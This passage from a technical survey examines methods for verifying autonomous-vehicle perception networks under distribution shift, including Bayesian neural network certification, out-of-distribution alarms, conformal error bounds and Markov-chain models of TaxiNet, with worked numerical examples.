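Gokavarapu and colleagues propose to obtain L from a verifier, which can bound how fast a network's output changes. Their proof that this is enough has a gap, because it compares the losses on two images as though both had the same distribution of correct answers, and neighbouring images can have different ones. For example, if a network reports "green" for every traffic light, its output never changes, so L would be 0 and, by their argument, its average loss could not rise under any covariate shift. But if 1% of the lights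 in the training images are red and 99% of those on the road are, its error rate rises from 1% to 99%, even though the correct answer for each image has stayed the same.

The L in the bound must also account for how quickly the correct answer changes as the image changes. A verifier cannot compute this rate from the network's weights. Finding it requires a description of which images show a red light, which the specification of a perception network lacks.

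Even a tight bound would barely constrain errors on rare inputs, because it applies to the average loss. If one frame in a million shows a pedestrian in a situation the detector has never learned, missing the pedestrian every time adds at most 0.000001 to that average.

### When simulated fog stands for real fog

Wu and colleagues used a program to add fog, shear and other shifts to images, and trained generators to imitate that program. Their proofs therefore cover a network's imitation of artificial shifts. For a generator trained on real pairs of clear and foggy photographs, they cite a theorem by Wong and Kolter showing that, if training goes well enough, the generator can with high probability produce an image close to the real foggy one. But a deterministic proof covers only the images that the generator outputs, so the verified network may still misclassify a real image that is merely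 close to one of them.

One could close this gap by measuring how far real images lie from generated ones and letting every generated pixel also vary by that much. The proof would then have to cover pixel neighbourhoods, like the earlier proofs, and Cohen and colleagues' runway detector lost most of its certificates at a change of only 0.0008. The generator would therefore have to be extremely accurate for the combined proof to succeed.

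Wu and colleagues accept that a formal specification rarely matches reality completely. They recommend inspecting the generated images and the counterexamples, then improving the generator or the classifier, whichever is at fault. This seems a sensible way to find mistakes, but it works better for counterexamples than for proofs, because a successful proof produces no image that would reveal what the generator leaves out.

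A network may give the same answer on a simulated scene as on the real one but base it on different evidence. For this reason, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* that matching answers, which engineers often use to judge a simulator, are not enough. A steering network might follow the lane markings in the real image and an artefact in the sky in the simulated one. A proof over the simulated images could then succeed because of the artefact, and would give no assurance on a road without it.

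To find out what evidence a network uses, Safaei and colleagues search for a small change to the image that shifts the network's output by a set amount. The pixels that had to change form a map of the decisive evidence, and the researchers compare the maps for a real image and its simulated counterpart. They tested ten image generators and three networks, which predict steering, drivable road area and lane lines. When a generator's images looked more realistic, or led to outputs closer to those for the real images, the maps were not reliably more similar, and the correlations were inconsistent and at most weak. In a control experiment with a deliberately planted difference, the maps revealed the difference even though the outputs matched.

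None of the three networks is an object detector, and the maps are noisy estimates. Safaei and colleagues describe their method as a diagnostic, not a safety certificate. They also tried using the maps to improve the generators but found no advantage on this benchmark.

The comparison needs a real photograph for every simulated one. Researchers can produce these pairs for ordinary streets by driving the route and then rebuilding it in the simulator. But there may be no real photograph of a person pushing a bicycle across an unlit road in thick fog, and researchers often simulate such scenes because real photographs of them are scarce.

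## Bayesian and stochastic detectors

Nobody can model every shift in advance, so some researchers want a detector whose output shows when its training did not prepare it for an image. An ordinary network's confidence score does this badly because, as Corbière (2022) points out in *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving*, modern networks tend to give over-confident predictions in unfamiliar situations instead of abstaining. A Bayesian neural network uses a probability distribution over sets of weights instead of a single set. If likely sets give different answers for an image, the training data did not determine the answer, and the car can slow down.

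### Averaging over many networks

A Bayesian network starts from a prior, a distribution over the weights w that its designers choose before training. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior, p(w | data), which favours weights that fit the training data. The prediction for an image x is the average over the posterior:

$$p(y \mid x, \text{data}) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\; p(w \mid \text{data})\; dw$$

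Suppose only three sets of weights are possible, with posterior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. They give probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, respectively, that a shape is a pedestrian. The Bayesian prediction is the weighted average, 0.45 + 0.24 + 0.02 = 0.71.

Nobody can compute this integral for a network with millions of weights, so every practical method approximates it. Variational inference usually gives each weight its own bell curve, whose centre and width are adjusted in training, then draws sets of weights from these curves and averages the outputs. The benchmark in *probly* (2026) draws 100 sets per prediction, which would mean running the network 100 times for every camera frame. Monte Carlo dropout switches off neurons at random on each run, both in training and in use. A deep ensemble averages the outputs of a handful of ordinary networks trained from different random starting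 weights. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo simulates a path through the possible weights that visits likely ones more often. It approximates the posterior most accurately of these methods, but it is very slow. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) reports that it took several hours on eight graphics processors even for small networks.

The choice of posterior approximation affects which disagreements between sampled networks the car can detect. *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* (Fisher and Marzouk, 2025) studies cases in which quite different weights fit the training data almost equally well but produce distinct clusters of predictions. An approximation with a single peak can miss all but one of these clusters. The sampled networks may then agree on an image even though the data leave real doubt about it.

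Each run of a stochastic detector produces a separate list of boxes, and the software must match boxes that refer to the same object. Suppose six runs out of ten return a box around an upright shape, each with a confidence of 0.8, and the other four return nothing there. Averaging over the six boxes gives 0.8, while counting the four empty runs as zeros gives 0.48. A planner that ignores everything below 0.5 would react to the shape only if the empty runs were left out of the average.

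### Disagreement and sensor noise

An averaged probability of 0.5 can mean that the image is blurred or that the network has never learned about such objects. Uncertainty of the latter kind is epistemic, and more training data could reduce it. More data would not sharpen a distant, blurred shape. The usual way to separate the two starts from entropy H, which is 0 for a certain answer and 1 bit for a fifty-fifty one:

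$$\text{epistemic part} = H(\text{average prediction}) - \text{average of } H(\text{each prediction})$$

If every sampled network outputs 0.5, the average prediction and each individual prediction have an entropy of 1 bit. The epistemic part is therefore 0, and the uncertainty comes from the image. If half the networks output 0.99 and the other half 0.01, the average is again 0.5, but each individual prediction has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so the epistemic part is 0.92 bits.

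This measure detects only disagreement between the networks. If every network classifies the sofa on the motorway as a vehicle with probability 0.99, the epistemic part is 0 and the total uncertainty is small.

In *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2017), McAllister, Gal and colleagues recommended Bayesian neural networks for driving. They argued that errors build up when each module passes only its best guess to the next, and that every module should instead accept and pass on uncertainty, through to the driving decision. A planner can then weigh how likely an error is against how harmful it would be. If hitting a pedestrian counts as 1,000 times worse than braking unnecessarily, braking is worthwhile whenever the probability of a collision exceeds about 0.1%, far below the confidence at which a detector would normally report a pedestrian.

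In the Tempe crash, Uber's software dropped the pedestrian's tracking history whenever the pedestrian's class changed. A module that passed on "vehicle, bicycle or something else" could have kept that history. The car must still have a safe response to uncertainty, and Waymo's remote assistance in Austin showed that asking a person is not always safe.

### How good the probabilities are after a shift

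A planner that weighs probabilities needs them to be calibrated, meaning that a detector is right about 90% of the time when it reports a confidence of 0.9. Calibration depends on the mix of images. Suppose that boxes with a confidence of 0.9 are correct 90% of the time in clear weather but only 60% of the time in fog. If 1% of these boxes come from foggy images, 89.7% of them are correct overall, so the detector looks well calibrated even though its scores are badly misleading in fog.

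*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia et al., 2019) compared several methods on shifted data. Accuracy and calibration worsened with every method as the shift grew. Deep ensembles held up best overall, and a few members were enough to get most of the benefit. A simple correction that rescales a network's confidence to fit held-out data worked well on data like the training data, but became less reliable as the shift increased. The study tested classifiers and used many artificial image corruptions.

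Izmailov and colleagues found that more faithful approximations of the posterior did worse under several kinds of covariate shift. In one experiment with small photographs, a Bayesian network sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo beat an ordinarily trained network by more than 5 percentage points on normal test images. On the most heavily pixelated images, however, its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for the ordinary network. In tests on handwritten digits in artificial fog, one Bayesian network did no better than guessing, while an ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy.

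### Weights that training never tested

Izmailov and colleagues start their explanation with pixels that never vary. In the handwritten-digit images, the corner pixels are black, with value 0, in every training example. A weight that multiplies such a pixel has no effect on any training prediction, so the data contain no information about it and its posterior remains equal to its prior. Ordinary training, which penalises large weights, instead pushes this weight towards zero.

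Suppose a neuron has 100 such weights, each with a prior standard deviation of 1, and fog raises the corner pixels from 0 to 0.3. The neuron's input barely changes in the ordinary network, where these weights are near zero. In each sampled Bayesian network, the input changes by 0.3 times the sum of 100 random weights, a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.3 × √100 = 3.

Averaging over many sampled networks does not cancel this noise, because a ReLU neuron sets negative values to 0. If a neuron's input was −1 before the fog, its output was 0, but with the noise its output averages 0.76, so later layers receive a signal unrelated to the digit.

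The same thing happens whenever some weighted sum of the inputs is constant across the training data. Convolutional layers, which YOLO detectors use, apply the same weights across the image, so the problem arises from a pattern that holds in every small patch of the training images, not from a dead corner alone. Random noise tends to break such patterns, while rotating or stretching an image tends to preserve them. Accordingly, the Bayesian networks in the experiments coped poorly with noise and comparatively well with rotation and stretching.

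Ensembles largely avoid the problem because each member is trained in the ordinary way, and dropout also stays close to ordinary training. But if every member has near-zero weights on part of the input, the members can't disagree about a new signal that appears only there, so the ensemble gives no warning of it. The ensemble should ignore the signal if it is haze, but not if it is an object.

Izmailov and colleagues also found a partial remedy, a prior that makes the first layer's weights vary little in directions in which the training images don't vary. With this prior, the Bayesian networks were competitive with ensembles on many shifts, but they still did worse than ordinarily trained networks on images with altered contrast. All of these networks were classifiers, and the evidence concerns only their accuracy. A network that is often wrong may still be useful to a planner that can slow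 down, provided the network's output clearly shows when a prediction is uncertain.

### What a proof means when the weights are random

A network with fixed weights either satisfies "P implies Q" or it does not. With random weights, some of the possible networks may satisfy the specification and others violate it. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, therefore ask how likely it is that a network drawn from the posterior is safe on the whole input set:

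$$P_{\text{safe}} = \Pr_{w \sim p(w \mid \text{data})}\big[\,\forall x \in P:\ Q(f_w(x))\,\big]$$

The definition contains no distribution over images, so a change in the weather can't invalidate a bound on this probability, just as it can't invalidate a deterministic proof.

A car that averages many networks never acts on one of them alone. For that case, Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, define decision robustness, which requires the averaged prediction to be correct for every input in P. The two properties can come apart completely. Suppose that P contains three images of a pedestrian, that three networks are equally likely, and that a score above 0.5 counts as a detection:

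| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Safe on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | no |
| Network B | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | no |
| Network C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | no |
| Average | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | yes |

The averaged prediction can detect the pedestrian in every image even when no single network is safe and P_safe is therefore 0. It can also fail when most of the networks are safe. If two networks score 0.55 on every image and the third scores 0.1, P_safe is two thirds, but the average is 0.4 and the car misses the pedestrian.

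### Proving whole boxes of weights safe

The 2020 method bounds P_safe from below by searching for regions of weights that a verifier can prove safe all at once. It draws a set of weights from the posterior and surrounds it with a box that lets each weight vary by a small margin. Bound propagation then computes bounds on the network's outputs that hold for every input in the input set and all weights in the box. If all outputs within these bounds satisfy Q, every network in the box is safe. Computing the bounds is harder than with fixed weights because each layer multiplies one range by another. For example, multiplying a weight between 0.9 and 1.1 by a value between −1 and 2 can give anything from −1.1 to 2.2.

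The method repeats this many times and adds up the posterior probability of the boxes proven safe. If three non-overlapping boxes hold 0.5, 0.3 and 0.15 of the probability, P_safe is at least 0.95. The remaining 0.05 is unknown, since the verifier may have failed to prove a safe region or never tried it. The 2023 work also computes upper bounds. If a verifier proved that boxes holding another 0.02 contain only unsafe networks, P_safe would lie between 0.95 and 0.98. If a car drew a new network for each frame, each draw would then be safe with probability at least 0.95, but up to one frame in 20 on average could still use an unsafe network.

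Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024) found in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* that the code behind the 2020 results added up the probabilities wrongly. In a network with two weights, for example, one proven box might cover the lower half of each weight's probability and another the upper half. Each box holds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the correct bound is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The code instead calculated the probability that the two boxes together covered for each weight, which is 1, and multiplied these values to get a bound of 1. This included combinations of a low weight with a high one, which no verifier had checked.

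Wicker and colleagues had reported a bound within 5% of a sampling estimate for a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 512 neurons. With the corrected code, the bound for that network averages 22%. The next table shows some of the corrected results beside those of Batten and colleagues, who enlarge each box step by step until the proof fails. The weight counts follow from the layer sizes.

| Network | Random weights | ε | 2020 method, corrected | Growing boxes |
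|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 1 layer of 128 neurons | 102,000 | 0.025 | 26.0% | 58.4% |
| Digits, 2 layers of 256 | 269,000 | 0.001 | 72.0% | 74.0% |
| Digits, 2 layers of 512 | 670,000 | 0.001 | 22.0% | 26.1% |
| Digits, 2 layers of 1,024 | 1,864,000 | 0.001 | 0% | 0% |
| Small photographs, convolutional | last three layers only | 0 | 22.0% | 35.6% |

The percentages are average lower bounds on P_safe. The largest digit network that yields any guarantee has about 670,000 weights. Its images have 784 pixels, while a typical YOLO detector takes more than a million input values. For the photographs, ε is 0, so the proof covers only the original images. Poor accuracy also lowers some of the percentages, since the network with two layers of 1,024 neurons labels just 68% of the test images correctly.

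Even these results make the method look better than it is, because the digit networks in the table are barely random. Batten and colleagues note that the networks' weights have standard deviations of about 0.00001. They therefore trained two more networks whose weights vary about 100 times as much, but these have only 50 and 150 neurons per layer.

Much of the difficulty comes from the number of weights. A box that extends three standard deviations either side of the centre contains 99.7% of the probability for one weight, but less than 8% for 1,000 independent weights, because all of them must lie in range at once. To contain half the probability for 670,000 weights, the box would have to extend about 4.9 standard deviations in every direction. The verifier would then have to prove the network safe even if all the weights took their worst values together, which almost never happens in a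 random draw.

Wicker and colleagues obtained useful bounds on the averaged predictions of a convolutional network with 471,000 parameters that separates two kinds of German traffic sign in 28 × 28 pixel colour images. For one picture of a speed-limit sign, they proved that the averaged probability of the correct class stays at or above 0.81 when every pixel value changes by up to two 8-bit levels. A car can average only finitely many networks, but with 100 draws, the chance that the average for any one image in this range falls below 0.5 is less than one in 200 million.

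The researchers also tested the network on a nonsense sign that belonged to neither class. They proved that neither class can reach a probability of 0.75 for any image in the neighbourhood of that sign, so the network will not classify any of these images confidently. This is the behaviour one would want for unfamiliar objects, but the proof covers only tiny changes to a sign that the researchers already had. Another nonsense sign would need its own proof, which might fail.

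Sampling avoids boxes of weights. *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) estimates P_safe, the probability that a drawn network is robust. Each draw has fixed weights, so an ordinary verifier can check it. If 194 draws in a row pass, P_safe is at least 98% with 98% confidence, however many weights the network has. The bound has a small chance of being false, and each drawn network must still be small enough for the verifier.

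In *Risk-Averse Certification of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) sample both inputs and weights, and report the worst results separately from the average. Their score is the probability of the most likely wrong class minus that of the correct class, so it runs from −1 for a confident correct answer to 1 for a confident error. For small images of clothing rotated by up to 15°, the average score was −0.12, slightly in favour of the correct class. The average over the worst quarter of cases was 0.96, so nearly all of those answers were confidently wrong. Each figure has a margin of 0.1. Sampling was fast, needing at most about 237,000 draws for images of digits at the strictest settings, but the method assumes a distribution of inputs that covariate shift may change.

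### Does the randomness cause the failures?

Zheng and colleagues propose the NeuroStrata architecture and blame long-tail failures partly on randomness. They write that perception built on "uncertain or stochastic processes such as (Bayesian) neural networks" often fails on unfamiliar inputs. They expect deterministic reasoning layers to reduce failures "caused by stochastic uncertainties".

Detectors with fixed weights also fail on unfamiliar inputs. A standard detector returns the same boxes each time it receives the same image, but the standard detectors that Li, Chen and colleagues tested missed most of the unusual road objects. Removing the randomness from a Bayesian detector does not prevent these failures either. If an engineer draws 100 sets of weights once, stores them and averages the outputs of the same 100 networks for every frame, the detector becomes deterministic. It will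 still miss much the same pedestrians in fog, and will repeat those misses each time it receives the same image.

The best evidence for Zheng and colleagues' claim is that sampling the weights clearly hurt accuracy on pixelated images (44%, against 69% for the ordinary network), but missing data and a poor assumption about how to fill the gap explain these results better than randomness does. The training images did not determine some of the weights, so those weights stayed random. The ordinary network did better because its training happened to set them to zero, which suited that shift. The prior that Izmailov and colleagues designed restored much of the lost accuracy while leaving the network random.

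Zheng and colleagues have a stronger argument when it comes to testing and proof. They want decisions to be deterministic so that engineers can use verification tools developed over decades. A fixed rule gives the same result whenever a test is repeated. If a random detector misses a pedestrian in 1% of its runs on the same recorded scene, a tester needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing even one miss. Proofs are also harder for random detectors. Batten and colleagues point out that exact methods for ordinary networks don't carry over directly, because they can't handle the products of uncertain weights.

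A planner can make deterministic decisions even if its detector is stochastic. For example, "slow down if the probability of a pedestrian exceeds 5%" is a fixed rule, and an engineer can prove that the planner obeys it regardless of how the probability was produced. The proof would not help if the detector assigned a probability of 1% to a pedestrian it had failed to recognise, which could happen with fixed or random weights.

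### Alarms for unfamiliar inputs

Many proposals add a monitor that scores how unfamiliar each frame is, for example by the epistemic part of the entropy, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Corbière argues for a measure that reflects class confusion as well as lack of knowledge, since a car also needs a warning when it can't interpret a familiar scene.

False alarms are a problem when unfamiliar frames are rare. Suppose one frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a monitor catches 95% of these but also raises an alarm on 5% of ordinary frames. At ten frames a second, it raises a false alarm every two seconds on average, and only about one alarm in 500 is real. To limit false alarms to one an hour, the monitor must raise them on only about 0.003% of ordinary frames. This requires a higher alarm threshold, which makes the monitor miss more unfamiliar frames. Some alarms on unfamiliar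 frames will also be unnecessary, because a detector can handle an unusual image correctly.

An engineer can set a monitor's false alarm rate from recordings of ordinary driving, and the rate will hold roughly as long as ordinary driving stays the same. The miss rate can't be estimated from those recordings. Measuring it requires a sample of unfamiliar frames, and the result applies only to objects and conditions like those in the sample. For example, a monitor that reliably flags snow and overturned trucks may still give a fallen sofa a normal score.

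## Statistical error bounds joined to symbolic verification

A car can drive safely with an imperfect detector if its controller can tolerate the detector's errors. Several research groups therefore replace the perception network with a model of its errors instead of verifying the network itself. They build this model by running the network on data with known correct answers and measuring its errors. A verifier then analyses this error model together with the rest of the car. The network can be any size, because the verifier doesn't have to bound its neurons, and the specification doesn't have to describe pedestrians in terms of pixels.

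### A car that keeps to its lane

Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, treat the network's output y as the true value plus an error v:

$$y_k = g(x_k) + v_k, \qquad u_k = h(y_k), \qquad x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k)$$

Here x is the car's state at step k, g(x) is the quantity the network estimates, h is the controller, u is its command, and f describes the car's physics. Engineers know f, g and h, so only v needs a bound.

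Suppose x is the car's distance in metres from the centre of its lane, and at each step the controller moves the car back by half the estimated distance. Then

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \tfrac{1}{2}(x_k + v_k) = \tfrac{1}{2}x_k - \tfrac{1}{2}v_k$$

If the car starts within 0.4 metres of the centre and no error exceeds 0.2 metres, it is within 0.3 metres after one step and within 0.25 after two. If the lane has half a metre of room on each side, the car never leaves it. This is a simple case of reachability analysis, which computes, for each step, a set containing every state the car could be in and checks that the set includes no unsafe state. With realistic physics, the computed sets are usually larger than necessary, and the excess accumulates from step to step.

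The proof is deterministic, but it assumes that no error exceeds 0.2 metres, which nobody can guarantee for every image. Conformal prediction gives an error bound that holds with a chosen probability.

### The 95th of 99 errors

Suppose engineers measure the network's error once on each of 99 drives and sort the results. They want a bound that the next drive's error will exceed at most 5% of the time. The method assumes that the 100 errors are exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. If they were shuffled, nobody could do better than chance at picking out the new one.

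The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It exceeds the 95th smallest of the 99 calibration errors only if its rank is 96 or higher, which has a probability of 5%. The 95th smallest error is therefore the required bound. For n calibration errors and a failure rate α, the bound q is the error with rank

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. As Bao, Min and colleagues (2026) note in *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems*, if no two errors are equal, the coverage (the probability that the bound holds) is at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), so the bound is barely more cautious than it needs to be. With fewer than 19 errors, the formula asks for a rank higher than n, and there is no finite bound at the 95% level.

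The derivation assumes nothing about the network or the shape of the error distribution. But the 95% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new drives. With 99 errors, the coverage of a bound from a single calibration set has a standard deviation of about two percentage points around 95%. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tested vehicle path predictions against the stricter requirement that at least 90% of calibration sets give at least 90% coverage. Ordinary conformal prediction reached 90% coverage on average but failed the stricter test, while methods designed for it passed.

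### Bounds that depend on the car's state

A proof about 90 steps needs error bounds that hold at all 90. Dividing a 5% failure rate equally among the steps leaves 0.056% for each, which requires at least 1,799 calibration runs and gives very wide bounds. Treating each run as a single example and recording its largest error is more efficient, but a large error at one step then widens the bound for the whole run.

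Waite and colleagues reduce this problem by letting the error bound depend on the state, since a camera image may blur more at high speed. In the lane example, suppose that errors can reach 0.6 metres near the edge of the lane but only 0.1 metres within 0.3 metres of the centre. With a single bound of 0.6 metres, the reachable set of a car that starts within 0.2 metres of the centre grows towards 0.6 metres on each side, and the proof fails. With two bounds, the car is within 0.15 metres of the centre after one step and never enters the region with large errors.

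The method divides the possible states into M regions. For each calibration run, it records the largest error in each region, then computes a conformal bound for that region with a failure rate of α/M. These failure rates sum to α, so the chance that any bound fails is at most α. Using more regions can make the bounds follow the errors more closely, but each bound then needs a lower failure rate. With seven regions, 1,500 runs and α = 5%, the bound for each region is the tenth largest of that region's 1,500 recorded errors. A search algorithm places the regions, giving more weight to states that the car visits often or early, because early errors have more time to grow.

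Waite and colleagues tested the method on the mountain car, a standard simulation in which a weak car in a valley must first roll up one side to gain enough speed to climb the other. A network estimates the car's position from a 400 × 600 pixel image, and the controller receives the true speed. They simulated 4,000 runs and kept half for testing. The table shows the size of the largest reachable set over 90 steps at 95% confidence.

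| Error bounds | Largest reachable set | Average time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| One for all states | 0.939 | 1,066 |
| A separate one for each time step | 0.225 | 1,044 |
| Three optimised regions | 0.203 | 2,084 |
| Seven equal regions | 0.203 | 9,745 |
| Seven optimised regions | 0.115 | 5,249 |

The track is 1.8 units long, so with a single bound the verifier can barely determine which half the car is on. Using seven optimised regions roughly halves the reachable set compared with the earlier method, which gives each time step its own bound, but the calculation takes five times as long. When a reachable set overlaps two regions, the verifier has to follow each possibility separately.

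The network was trained on images with altered contrast, but all 4,000 runs used blurred images. The 95% guarantee still applies, because the calibration runs had the same blur as the test runs. Conformal prediction requires calibration data that resemble what the car will meet in use, whether or not they resemble the training data. The calibration and test runs must also use the same controller, since a different one would steer the car through different states and so change the errors. Waite and colleagues leave new controllers, and the move from a simulator to a real vehicle, to future work.

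In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) extend the method to a one-tenth-scale racing car that senses the track with lidar. They divide the states along two dimensions, let the failure rate differ between regions, and merge overlapping branches of the calculation to save time. They report much smaller reachable sets than with bounds for each time step.

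Error bounds can be more cautious than safety requires, because not every large error is dangerous. Suppose a car's software predicts a pedestrian two metres from its path, with an error bound of one metre, but she is four metres away. The error exceeds the bound, but the planned path is still safe. Bao and colleagues therefore calibrate the set of safe decisions directly, by measuring how far each past set of decisions had to shrink to exclude every unsafe one. This leaves the planner more options at the same confidence level, but it also relies on exchangeability.

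### One error model for each lighting condition

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) models how often each error occurs, whereas Waite and colleagues bound its size. The main example is TaxiNet, a Boeing network that helps steer an aircraft along a taxiway. It uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading. Watson and colleagues sort these estimates into five positions and three headings. The aircraft fails if it strays more than 8 metres from the centreline or turns more than 35° away from it.

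TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's heading correctly in 91% of bright images but only 54% of dark ones. When the aircraft was centred and straight in a dark image, the network gave the correct answer 499 times and one particular wrong heading 621 times. Watson and colleagues convert such counts into the probability of each estimate in each aircraft state, separately for bright and dark images. The controller's response to the estimate determines the next state, so these probabilities define a Markov chain, a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to every other. Applying the table 20 times gives the probability of failure within a 20-step scenario.

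The next table shows the highest probability of failure over two scenarios if the aircraft has at least a 90% probability of starting centred and straight.

| First 20 steps | Next 20 steps | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| bright | bright | 3.0% |
| bright | dark | 32.3% |
| dark | bright | 36.8% |
| dark | dark | 55.1% |
| all images pooled | all images pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled model, which ignores lighting, overstates the danger in bright light tenfold and greatly understates it in the dark.

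If nobody knows when the light will change, a proof rule can still bound the risk. Watson and colleagues illustrate it with a system that has two ordinary states. A scenario leads to failure with a probability of 20% from the first state and 10% from the second. Suppose that neither state has a probability above 70% at the start. The worst allowed start is then 70% in the first state and 30% in the second, for a failure probability of 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 17%. (The paper gives 15%, which the 70/30 start exceeds.) A solver also checks that, if no failure occurs, neither state has a probability above 70% at the end. The next scenario then starts under the same condition and fails with a probability of at most 17% too. If every scenario passes both checks with the same failure bound ε, the probability of failure over k scenarios in any order is at most

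$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^k$$

For TaxiNet in any mixture of bright and dark scenarios, Watson and colleagues found a suitable starting condition with ε = 0.306, which allows a failure probability of up to 97% over ten scenarios. Even in constant bright light, an ε of 0.01 allows a failure probability of up to 63% over 100 scenarios. A guarantee for a long journey therefore needs an extremely low failure rate in each scenario.

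Their other example is F1Tenth, a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car that uses lidar. From a good start, it fails with a probability of at most 33.8% over four left turns and 6.9% over four right turns, and never on straight track. The rule gives an ε of 0.74 for any track built from all three kinds of segment, and 0.13 for tracks without left turns. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is not tight and that the probabilities should be taken with "a grain of salt" because they come from highly simplified models. A developer can still learn from the probabilities that the left turns need work.

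The Markov chain also assumes that the distribution of the network's errors depends only on the current state and the lighting. Suppose the network errs in 10% of frames, and five consecutive errors steer the aircraft off the taxiway. If the errors are independent, the probability that the network errs in five given frames is 0.001%. If glare makes it err in all five whenever it errs in one, the probability is 10%. The calculation also treats the measured frequencies as exact, whereas a conformal bound allows for the limited number of examples. The rule covers bright and dark conditions in any order, but it covers fog only if someone has collected foggy images and built a table for them.

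### Conformal bounds for full-size detectors

*Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) applies conformal methods to networks that draw boxes around objects, which TaxiNet and the mountain car's network do not do. It tests two detectors with different architectures, YOLOv8 and DETR, on a large collection of everyday photographs, with 2,500 images for calibration and another 2,500 for testing. The method adjusts the confidence threshold, adds a margin around each remaining box, and replaces each class label with a set of possible classes.

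To choose the margin, they give each image a loss between 0 and 1, for example the share of its objects that the enlarged boxes don't completely contain. They increase the margin λ until

$$\frac{L_1(\lambda) + \dots + L_n(\lambda) + 1}{n+1} \leq \alpha$$

The extra 1 accounts for the worst possible loss on the new image. If new images come from the same distribution as the calibration images, their average loss is then at most α.

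The measured losses stayed at or very close to their targets for both detectors, but the boxes sometimes became very large. When the method allowed a combined error of 20% for location and class, boxes meant to contain whole objects grew to 1.3 times their original width and height with DETR and 3.9 times with YOLOv8. One likely reason is that the method pairs a missed object with another predicted box, and the margin must then be large enough for that box to reach the object.

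The best figures for location and class came from different settings. At a combined error of 10%, pairing objects with boxes by position enlarged the boxes by 6% but left an average of 44 possible classes per box. Pairing them by class left about one class but enlarged the boxes 15-fold. A compromise gave boxes 1.4 times as large with about nine classes each. The guarantee does not limit false detections, and a car that brakes for objects that aren't there can also cause accidents.

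*Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (Ries, Kassem Sbeyti et al., 2026) uses three driving datasets, including CODA, which contains unusual objects. It computes a separate error bound for each of a box's four coordinates. Each coordinate may fail only 1.25% of the time if the failure rate for the whole box is to stay at 5%. With 99 calibration errors, the bound for each coordinate would be the largest error measured.

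Their detector also estimates the noise in each prediction, and they divide each error by this estimate before computing the bound. Suppose one box has a 4-pixel error and estimated noise of 2, and another has a 20-pixel error and estimated noise of 10. The ratio is 2 for both, so a bound of 2 on the ratio gives the first box a 4-pixel margin and the second a 20-pixel margin. Without this scaling, every box would need a 20-pixel margin to cover both errors. Scaling raised the IoU by up to 19%.

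Ries and colleagues report that scaling does not reduce coverage, even on data from a different domain. They compared two conformal methods with each other, so the result does not guarantee that either reaches its target coverage after a shift. They also note that a change of domain may violate exchangeability.

### How far coverage can fall

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If the error has at most a 5% probability of exceeding the conformal bound under calibration conditions, and the distance between those conditions and the road is 0.2, that probability is at most 25% on the road, so guaranteed coverage falls from 95% to 75%. Stricter calibration could not restore the 95% guarantee, because even perfect coverage during calibration would guarantee only 80% on the road.

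This worst case is plausible. If none of the calibration images show fog, 20% of the images on the road do, and the bound fails on every foggy image, coverage is 0.8 × 95% = 76%. The loss can be far greater when the guarantee covers a whole run. If each of 90 frames had an independent 20% chance of fog, almost every run would contain a foggy frame. No calibration run contains one, so the distance between the two distributions of runs would be almost 1, and the guarantee would be worthless.

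Unlike the Wasserstein bound on average loss, this calculation places no condition on how fast the loss changes. But slightly brightening every image can raise the total variation distance between the image distributions to 1. The calculation needs only the distance between the error distributions, which can be much smaller. In *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a simple model predicts vehicle paths by assuming constant speed and direction. The 90th percentile of its error was nearly the same in Boston and Singapore, at 23.9 metres in one city and 23.7 in the other. A camera-based detector would probably be more sensitive to a change of city, because its errors depend on what the streets look like.

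The symbolic part of the argument is deterministic, so it remains valid under any shift. But the car can't check while driving that the errors stay within their bounds, because measuring an error requires knowing the true position.

Coverage can also fail without any shift, because 95% is an average. If fog makes up 1% of the data, a bound can fail on every foggy image and still reach 95% overall by holding for 96% of the other images. Andéol and colleagues point out that a guarantee for each individual input is impossible without further assumptions. The same problem arises with the mountain car. Its calibration runs start anywhere between −0.55 and −0.45, but the reachable sets in the table above are for starts between −0.51 and −0.49, a fifth of that range. If all the failures fell in that fifth, the failure rate there would be 25%.

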